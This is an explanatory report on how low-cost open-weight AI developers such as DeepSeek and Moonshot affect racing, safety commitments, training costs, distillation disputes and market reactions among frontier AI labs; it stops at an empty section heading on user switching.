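# How low-cost frontier entrants change racing and safety norms among AI labs

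## What a low-cost frontier entrant is, and what it might change

A low-cost frontier entrant is an artificial intelligence developer that reaches or nears the front of the field with much less money or computing power than the companies already there. The best-known examples are two Chinese start-ups. DeepSeek, of Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025, and Moonshot AI, of Beijing, released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Both let anyone download their models. The American companies they were approaching, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had made public promises about how they would test and guard dangerous systems. Competition from lower-cost developers might lead these companies to move faster or to keep their promises less fully.

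The frontier is the set of the world's most capable models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a developer whose best models are in that set. People draw the boundary very differently. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used data from the research group Epoch AI to count 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. A list that long must include many models well short of the best.

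### Training, running and open weights

The models at issue are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code and can carry out long tasks on a computer. Each model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them. During training, as Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, an algorithm adjusts the weights while the model processes vast amounts of data, until it predicts text well. Running the model means using the finished weights to compute an answer to each request. A lab pays for training before the model has any customers, while the cost of running it grows with the number of customers.

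A developer that can train a model may still struggle to run it for all the customers who want it. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

Most leading American models stay on their developers' servers. Customers use them through an app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests and is billed by the token (a word or piece of a word). An open-weight model is one whose trained weights anyone can download, run and alter. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) distinguishes this from open source, which adds the training data and code that outsiders need to study or reproduce the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full data recipe. Licences also vary. DeepSeek uses the permissive MIT licence,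 while Moonshot's licence for K3 requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement.

"Anyone" needs qualification too. The larger version of DeepSeek's V4 model takes up 865 gigabytes (Willison, 2026, *DeepSeek V4*), so most people will use it through a hosting company. Safety depends on who controls the model. A lab that runs its own model can watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to a copy on someone else's machine, and the owner of that machine can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards.

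Frontier labs set out their safety promises and results mainly in two kinds of document. A safety framework is a published policy that links dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or hacking, to the safeguards the lab says it will apply. Some frameworks contain a competitor clause, which makes the lab's safeguards depend on what other developers do. A system card is a report, published with a particular model, on that model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Outsiders can compare the two to see whether the lab kept its promises, as far as the card discloses this.

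### The main releases

- December 2024: DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model with open weights.
- 20 January 2025: DeepSeek released R1, which it built on V3 and trained to reason through a problem in writing before answering. American technology shares fell sharply a week later.
- 24 April 2026: DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in two sizes. DeepSeek itself put the gap to the leading closed models at roughly three to six months, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*.
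- 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing): Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3. The weights followed on 27 July, as Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*.
- 23 October 2026: Moonshot began selling access to an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and released its weights on 4 November.

V3 and R1 mattered mostly as a demonstration. Gordon (2026), in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*, credits them with showing that a developer could reach frontier-level performance with relatively tiny resources. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and GLM 5.3, from another Chinese developer, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's revenue. If they are right, R1 could have changed what rivals expected well before any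 entrant took much of their business.

### How near is "near the frontier"?

The catch-up lag is one way to measure how close a follower is to the leading labs. It is the time between a capability first appearing at a leading lab and the follower matching it. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the time from the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat each open model's score on a common index to the day the open model's weights became public.

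| Model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

The lag halved from R1 to K3.1 Pro. But even before R1 existed, Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, had a lag of 71 days, so a short lag doesn't prove that entry was cheap. The lag also grows by a day each day until the next open release, and for K3.1 Pro it had grown from 64 days to 93 by 3 December. Using the day Moonshot first sold access, instead of the day it released the weights, would cut the 64 days to 52. Labs may also have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, as Raschka points out, in which case all of these numbers are too low.

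Other estimates are similar. Mozilla put the average lag at about four months, on both a general capability index and a measure of the length of tasks a model can complete. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said only that open-weight models were less than a year behind.

An entrant can be at the frontier in one field and months behind in another, so an average can hide a wide gap in the abilities that worry safety researchers most. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested K3's hacking skills and published the results as NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Such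 a gap can close quickly. Three months later K3.1 Pro scored 95% on a different security test where K3 had scored 58%, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. But in Moonshot's own comparison, K3.1 Pro scored 38% on a set of scientific computing tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 68%.

### Cheap, Chinese and open-weight

DeepSeek and Moonshot are low-cost, Chinese and open-weight, so it is easy to attribute the effects of one trait to another. Other companies have only some of these traits. Amazon is neither Chinese nor short of money, yet it released Ergo with open weights (Amazon, 2026). Alibaba is Chinese and publishes weights, but it is a technology giant. The French company Mistral has far less money than the American leaders and releases open models, but its Mistral Large 4 scored 39% on Amazon's private software engineering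 tasks, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it hardly counts as a frontier entrant. For twelve days in the autumn of 2026, Moonshot's own K3.1 Pro competed with the leading models while its weights were still private.

"Cheap" can mean that a model cost little to train, that its developer has little money, or that customers pay little to use it. A model can be cheap in one of these senses but not the others. K3.1 Pro went on sale at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A developer that starts with little money may also raise more later. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion by October 2026 (Peng, 2026, *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*).

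An entrant's nationality affects how governments treat it. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) describes an American order from October 2026 that restricts DeepSeek's place in federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese proposal from the same month to require approval before frontier models go abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technology. Neither measure depends on what a model cost to train, and an equally low-cost developer in Paris would face neither.

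The three traits are at least partly connected, however. American export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher whom Krywko interviewed, argues that this shortage makes open weights more attractive, because other companies can run the model on hardware its developer does not own. Chan thinks the chip restrictions are only part of the reason for the open releases.

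### Three questions

Low-cost entrants could make dangerous capabilities arrive sooner in two ways. Leading labs might hurry because a follower is close, which would speed up the frontier itself. Or a capability that a few companies had kept under control might reach everyone sooner as a download. An entrant could cause this wider access without speeding up the frontier.

Low-cost entrants might lead labs to weaken their voluntary commitments. A lab might rewrite its safety framework to require less, or it might leave the text alone and spend less time on the tests, which would be harder for the public to notice.

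Low-cost entrants may shift safety work toward open-weight models. Much of the protection around a closed model runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests and ban users. If models of similar ability are available to download, researchers may turn to safeguards that still work after the weights are altered, or to defences outside the model.

Answering any of the three questions requires a comparison with what would have happened without the low-cost entrants. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already competing with one another, governments press labs both to hurry and to hold back, and training methods improve regardless of which labs are competing. If a lab shortens its testing in a month when both Anthropic and Moonshot have released strong models, the timing alone cannot show whether it was responding to either of them, or to which one.

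### Four ways to act on a race

Racing means developing AI at or near full speed because rivals might otherwise get ahead. A new entrant can affect a race in four ways, and one release can have several of these effects.

A low-cost entrant adds another competitor. If advanced AI carries a shared hazard, a risk of disaster that one developer's work creates and all developers bear, then each additional developer is another possible source of disaster and another party that would have to agree to any slowdown. But a larger field also lowers each competitor's chance of winning the prize, the extra gain that goes to the leader, so some may try less hard. The field is already fairly crowded by some measures. On OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many companies' models, Akimitsu found about a dozen suppliers in July 2026, none with more than 19% of usage. OpenRouter may not be typical of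 the whole market.

A low-cost entrant that publishes its work can lower costs for other developers too. Moonshot published K3's weights, a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report from the Chinese state media outlet Xinhua. Moonshot says on its Kimi website that changes in design and training made K3 about two and a half times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power into capability. Other developers can copy what works, and the richest labs can apply it with far more chips than Moonshot has. Developers can also train their models on the outputs of an open model, a practice called distillation. Cheaper methods might therefore help followers catch up or help the leaders extend their lead. An entrant that kept its methods and weights secret would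 add a rival but do much less to lower other developers' costs.

A low-cost entrant shrinks the leader's lead, which is time the leader can use for testing without losing first place. A lab that holds a finished model back for 60 days uses up almost all of a 64-day lead, but less than half of a 130-day one. This assumes that the follower advances at its own pace. If the follower learns by distilling the leader's released models, holding a model back delays the follower too, so the leader loses less of its lead than simple subtraction suggests.

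Finally, it competes away profits. Cloutier and colleagues describe a fear among investors and labs that if open models stay close enough to the frontier at a fraction of the price, models will become a commodity and the leading labs' margins will collapse. Those margins help pay for the next round of training and for safety staff and tests. Lower profits might slow a lab down or leave it with less to spend on precautions. They might also push it to race harder, if only the best model still commands a high price. Entrants also undercut one another. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3 and at half the rate of Claude Opus 5.5, and Franzen notes that DeepSeek and Xiaomi were still cheaper.

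## Why a late entrant can train a strong model cheaply

DeepSeek is known for training models cheaply largely because the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the cost of training V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, at $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated this figure by counting the hours its GPUs (the chips that do the calculations) spent on each stage of training and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU per hour.

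| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens of text | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training, the final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, so pre-training lasted about 54 days. Its reported GPU hours are believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3's size and data and estimated about 2.5 million GPU hours. The paper's dollar estimate was only $2.9 million because it assumed cheaper computing.

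### What the $5.6 million leaves out

According to DeepSeek's report, the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on the model's design, algorithms and data. It counts only chip rent, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of gathering data. A company that owns its chips has to pay for them up front. Post-training also used outputs from one of DeepSeek's own R1-series models, and the 5,000 GPU hours counted for post-training are unlikely to cover that model's development.

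R1 added only $294,000 to the cost of V3. DeepSeek disclosed that figure in September 2025 in the supplement to its *Nature* paper, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported. The GPU hours in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) give the same total. DeepSeek ran 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version, R1-Zero, and for another 80 hours to train R1, and used 5,000 GPU hours to prepare examples. The total is about 147,000 GPU hours, again at $2 each. The final training runs for V3 and R1 therefore cost about $5.9 million together.

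Estimates of DeepSeek's total spending are far higher. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, valued them at around $1 billion and on that basis judged DeepSeek's total spending "not vastly different" from that of American labs. He said the report about the chips might be wrong. He also runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

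More reliable spending figures are available for two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because they had to disclose them before selling shares in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares both companies with OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
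|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are estimates with wide margins of error, but all three companies spent most of the money on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. If DeepSeek's share lay in the same range, its $5.9 million of final runs would imply $26 million to $61 million of research computing. Comparing DeepSeek's $6 million with an American lab's billions sets the cost of one model's final training runs against a whole company's budget. In a fairer comparison, MiniMax and Z.ai still each spent less than 5% of what OpenAI did.

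DeepSeek's low spending may reflect limited access to chips more than limited money. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem and that bans on chip shipments were. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, similarly said in Fortune (2026) that her company had to concentrate on research and efficiency because it couldn't simply add computing power. But Amodei doubts that the export controls were the main cause of DeepSeek's innovations.

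### What V4 and Kimi K3 cost

Less is public about the newer models. According to DeepSeek's V4 report, the larger version, V4-Pro, trained on 33 trillion tokens and uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion. Multiplying the two figures for each model gives a rough measure of training computation, which was about three times as high for V4-Pro as for V3. At V3's training efficiency and GPU rental price, V4-Pro's pre-training would have cost about $16 million.

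Moonshot did not disclose the number or type of chips it used to train K3, how long training took, or how many tokens it used, according to *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a guide to K3's pre-training from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters per token. If it trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, which is a guess, the same arithmetic gives a cost of about $33 million. CNBC reported a training cost of $4.6 million for an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The Star's *Why new model of China’s Moonshot AI stirs ‘DeepSeek moment’ debate* (2025) noted that Moonshot did not comment on that figure.

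The cost of a final run has probably risen several-fold since V3, but it is still small compared with the roughly $500 million OpenAI spent on final runs in 2024.

### Using fewer weights, less memory and shorter numbers

In an ordinary, or dense, language model, every token passes through every weight. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its layers into many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the few highest-scoring experts process it. The model can therefore store a great deal while using only part of it for each token.

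| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |

Training figures in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) show roughly how much computation a model saves by using only some of its parameters for each token. The Swiss model Apertus-70B is dense, so it used all 70 billion of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion. Both were trained on about the same amount of text, but Apertus took about 6 million GPU hours, on better chips, and V3 took 2.8 million.

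Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train because the router can send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the others idle along with the chips that hold them. To balance the load, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts after each step of V3's training and raised those of underused ones. A mixture-of-experts design also doesn't make the whole model smaller. In the 16-bit format common in training, K3's weights alone take up about 5.6 terabytes, enough to fill some seventy chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each.

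The changes to attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, also aim to save memory. To avoid repeating calculations, the computer stores a set of numbers for every token so far, and this store grows with the text. V3 compresses each token's entry into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the rest when needed. V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens, four at a time in some layers and 128 at a time in others. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the stored memory that DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 needed. In most of K3's layers, Moonshot replaced the growing store with a fixed-size grid of numbers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. These savings mainly make a model cheaper to run, but they also help in training, because modern post-training has the model generate enormous amounts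 of text.

DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers take half the memory, and Denain and Wu assume in their estimates that they make the chips' top speed about 1.5 times as high. Rounding errors can build up and spoil a training run, but DeepSeek says in its report that V3 was the first demonstration that the method works for an extremely large model. V4 stores most of its expert weights in four bits, which saves memory but does not yet speed up the arithmetic on existing chips.

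The H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, has slower connections to other chips than the H100 sold elsewhere. DeepSeek hid most of the delay by writing software that keeps the chips calculating while data travels between them.

### Training on answers a computer can check

Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but often fails at problems that take many steps. Developers used to improve its reasoning by training it on worked solutions written by people. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. V3's base model made several attempts at a problem in mathematics or programming, and a simple program checked the final answers and the format. Training then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts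 more likely. DeepSeek scored each attempt against the others in its group, which avoided the cost of training a second model as a judge.

R1-Zero's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. The run cost about $200,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax spent $530,000 on reinforcement learning for its M1 model. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. R1-Zero's answers mixed English and Chinese and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added further training stages, with some worked examples, to make R1.

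Timing explains part of the low price. Amodei pointed out that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 still brought huge gains, which meant several companies could produce good reasoning models at once. He expected this to end quickly as the leaders scaled up their spending to hundreds of millions of dollars. The work has grown since then, with Moonshot training K3 to carry out long computer tasks inside 51 million small virtual machines.

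### Learning from what others publish

A follower can skip many of the experiments that leaders ran to find out what works. Denain and Wu note that developers can learn from papers, rumours, the behaviour of a rival's model, or simply the knowledge that something is possible. We would therefore expect followers to spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs than leaders do. MiniMax does, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to show whether the pattern holds generally.

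AI developers have learned from one another. Nvidia showed in 2021 how to spread a trillion-parameter model over 3,072 chips, and developers everywhere have used such methods since. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's weights that the researcher Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Moonshot then scaled up. Moonshot has also published the code for K3's attention, its virtual machines and the communication between its experts.

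### Distillation

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model (the teacher) difficult questions, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model (the student) on them. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to Chinese developers because one expensive query can be used again and again. The student does not acquire all of the teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs advanced chips.

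Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industrial use (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. They warned that developers who relied too much on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs. In an earlier review, Reuters found Chinese military researchers using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in the same way (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

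In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, in an advisory of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Distillation is legal and common, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. American officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July and warned that some distillation could amount to intellectual property theft. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

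The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The evidence of copying differs by company. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models, more than DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The evidence is weaker for DeepSeek's R1. Researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had trained R1 on their models' outputs. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, though it acknowledged that the base model had probably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees,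 could not rule out copying, but he thought other labs' results with DeepSeek's recipe showed that it probably worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

Most of the projects that Reuters described involved smaller models, so they show that distillation is widespread but not how much it contributed to V4 or K3. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the American outputs, which only the developers can do. The term "distillation" also covers practices that nobody disputes. DeepSeek made V4 by training separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields and then distilling them into a single model. Outputs also flow from China to America. Thinking Machines, an American lab, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

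### Was DeepSeek ahead of the trend?

Amodei's main argument was that V3's cost should have surprised nobody. Better algorithms and hardware steadily reduce the cost of reaching a given level of ability, by a factor of about four a year by Amodei's guess. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for "a few $10M's", and Amodei considered V3 worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in computing. Together, these two factors implied that a model like V3 should have cost about one-eighth as much as Sonnet, which made V3 "on-trend at best".

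The conclusion depends on how quickly better algorithms reduce the computing needed. A team led by Amodei estimated in 2020 that algorithms alone cut it by a factor of 1.68 a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, found that the requirement halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year. We can assume that Sonnet cost $30 million, one plausible reading of Amodei's phrase, and accept both the one-year gap and the twofold allowance for quality.

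| Yearly fall in cost | Expected cost of a model like V3 |
|---|---|
| 1.68-fold | $8.9 million |
| 2.8-fold | $5.3 million |
| 4-fold | $3.8 million |

V3's $5.6 million is well within this range. But the expected costs depend as much on the allowance for quality as on the rate. Without that allowance, all three double, and V3 looks cheaper than the trend in every case.

The size of V3's saving also depends on which American model it is compared with. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3 and took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that V3 matched or beat it with one-eleventh of the hours. A fourfold yearly trend would predict a saving of less than half over five months. Llama was a dense model, so it may have been an unusually expensive way to reach that level. V3 was a large advance on the best open model with published costs,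 but perhaps an ordinary one by Anthropic's private standards.

Later figures support Amodei's view that American labs would make similar savings. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss model, released in August 2025, took 2.1 million GPU hours to train, fewer than V3, although on better chips. Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency for K3 over K2, which was released a year earlier. This suggests that one leading entrant progressed somewhat more slowly than Amodei's guess of fourfold a year. However, Moonshot's figure covers design, training and data but not cheaper hardware, which Amodei's guess includes.

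### Who gains when training gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) argues that falling costs have two effects. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach any given level of performance, and the performance effect is that each developer can reach a higher level on the same budget. The biggest spenders will therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others will reach them later.

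In a hypothetical example Amodei used, a $10 million model solves 40% of important coding tasks, a $100 million model solves 60%, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points. If everyone becomes four times as efficient, the same budgets produce models that solve 52% and 72%. The gap is still 20 points, but the price of a model that solves half the tasks falls from about $32 million to $8 million. If a dangerous ability appears at that level, many more developers can now afford it. Meanwhile, the leader has moved on to abilities that nobody had before.

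This assumes that both developers get the improvement, that they keep spending as much as before and that models keep getting better with more computing power. If a developer keeps an improvement secret, only that developer benefits. Amodei expected the leaders to put all their savings into stronger models because greater intelligence is so valuable. Moonshot also used its savings to build a bigger model. It warned in its technical report that open models would fall further behind the best closed ones if developers kept refining base models of about the same size, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

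Cheaper training alone can't easily explain how close the followers are. By Denain and Wu's estimates, OpenAI spent about 18 times as much on final runs as Z.ai. If training costs fell fourfold a year, Z.ai would need about two years to afford what OpenAI had already trained. Yet the best open models trail by months. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI spread its money over several models. Still, distillation and borrowing results that leaders paid to discover could explain much of the difference. Public tests may also understate the leaders' advantage.

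### How long the catch-up takes

The most recent measured lag at release is Raschka's figure of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Other estimates conflict with Raschka's, mostly because they measure different things. Amodei estimated that V3 matched American models 7 to 10 months older. Raschka's figure for R1, released a month after V3, is a little over four months, but R1 was a reasoning model, which the field had only just begun to build. DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months for V4 refers to standard reasoning tests, on which V4-Pro scored slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In DeepSeek's internal tests of longer tasks, V4-Pro only approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was then five months old.

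K3 came sooner than many people expected. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had thought a Chinese lab would need another six months to approach the best American models. It also reported that one public ranking put K3 first in the world, though Moonshot said on its Kimi website that K3 still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall.

### Cheap to train, expensive to serve

Requests in the 48 hours after K3's launch far exceeded Moonshot's forecasts and brought its computing cluster close to full capacity, according to the company's notice to users (TechNode, 2026). Moonshot suspended new subscriptions and reserved its available computing power for existing subscribers. The Next Web's *Kimi K3 is so popular Moonshot ran out of GPUs* reports that the company planned to reopen subscriptions in batches and, because long coding tasks use far more computing than ordinary chat, moved programming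 into a separate subscription.

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, which was not a deep discount. *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) contrasts this with R1, which DeepSeek had priced as a cheap substitute for American models. Once K3's weights were public, other companies with spare chips could serve it too, so Moonshot's own chip shortage did not have to limit how widely the model spread.

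## How share prices, model prices and investment responded

### The fall of January 2025

DeepSeek's R1 suggested that strong models might need far fewer chips than investors had assumed. Nvidia's shares closed 16.9% lower on 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the biggest one-day loss for any stock, according to Opening Bell Daily. investingLive's *US equity close* (2025) reported that the loss was double the previous record.

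Shares in other companies that had gained from data-centre construction also fell. Asia Business Daily's *Shock in the U.S. Stock Market Over China's Low-Cost, High-Quality AI Development* reported that Broadcom, which designs AI chips, lost 17.4%, AMD 6.4% and Alphabet 4.0%. The power producer Vistra fell 28%. But more American shares rose than fell that day.

Many of the gainers were companies that might use AI. *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) compared American companies that had discussed generative AI in their 2023 and 2024 earnings calls with those that had not, excluding suppliers of models and hardware. It measured abnormal returns, the part of a share's movement that general market movements do not explain. From 21 to 28 January, the likely users of AI gained about 1.2% relative to the other companies, a gain worth roughly $200 billion across 733 likely users.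 AI developers and their hardware suppliers had an abnormal return of −4.6%.

The likely users kept their gains over the following month. The gains were larger among companies short of funds and among those with sensitive data to protect. A company can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to a supplier, so investors were probably responding to R1's open weights as well as its low cost.

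Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day. American technology shares soon resumed their climb after OpenAI, Anthropic and others announced investments worth billions, according to InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Wall Street Journal report.

### Why the fall came a week late

DeepSeek had published V3's low training cost in December and released R1 on 20 January. American exchanges were closed that day, but then traded for four days before the crash.

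The best explanation for the delay is that attention to DeepSeek took time to build. Zhao found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the release date, climbed steadily and peaked on 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, the day before the exchanges reopened, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Investors could also compare DeepSeek with the $500 billion AI initiative led by OpenAI, which President Trump had announced only the week before.

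Some investors may have spent the week testing R1 or waiting for experts to test it, so the delay may have been partly reasonable caution. Either way, the size of the fall on 27 January is a poor measure of what R1 added technically, because most of the facts were already public.

### The fall of July 2026

Kimi K3 became news in the United States on Friday 17 July 2026. The fall in Nvidia's share price that day was about an eighth as large as its fall in January 2025.

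| Change at close | 27 January 2025 | 17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −16.9% | −2.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% | −1.4% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.0% |
| Dow Jones | +0.6% | −0.8% |

The losses look larger over a longer period. According to Webull, the main index of American-listed chip shares fell about 10% that week, its worst since April 2025, and closed more than 20% below its 22 June peak. But K3 can't explain a decline that began in June. Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, reported that chip shares had been under pressure for weeks because investors feared that prices had risen too far. Chip shares lost 4.3% on Thursday. Alphabet fell nearly 4.5% the same day, which Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as chip stocks sink on AI spending concerns* (2026) attributed to a reported delay to its Gemini 3.5 Pro model. War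 with Iran was also pushing up oil prices. Choe wrote only that K3 "further shook" the markets. With so much other news that week, it would be hard to isolate K3's effect even with a study like Zhao's.

Some of the heaviest losses were in Asia. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing, which makes Nvidia's chips, fell 7.3% on the Friday. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, lost almost 40% in two trading sessions in Hong Kong, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Investors had regarded Z.ai as China's best open-source developer before K3, so one low-cost entrant caused some of the worst losses at another. The same article quotes Tony Sycamore, an analyst at the trading firm IG, as saying that valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. Neither company was publicly traded, so the figure reflects a change in estimates rather than recorded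 share sales.

AI shares were rising again by 21 July. But on 26 July the chip index, which had doubled in the first half of the year, was still down 17% for the month (Wittenstein and Vlastelica, 2026, *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*).

### Price cuts below the top models

*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported in late August 2026 that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic had abandoned a planned price rise for Claude Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 cost $10 per million output tokens, while Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40.

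After an 80% price cut, customers must use Luna five times as much for OpenAI's revenue from it to stay the same. For Terra, they need to use only 25% more.

Chinese competition is a plausible cause of the cuts, as the headline suggests, but so are competition between OpenAI and Anthropic and the falling cost of running a model of a given ability. The reported cuts did not extend to GPT-5.6 Sol, which ranked above K3, and Sonnet 5 was not Anthropic's best model. We would expect this pattern if competition from cheap models were strongest just below the frontier. The entrants were not always trying to be cheapest, since K3 cost more per output token than Sonnet 5.

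### How far American users have switched

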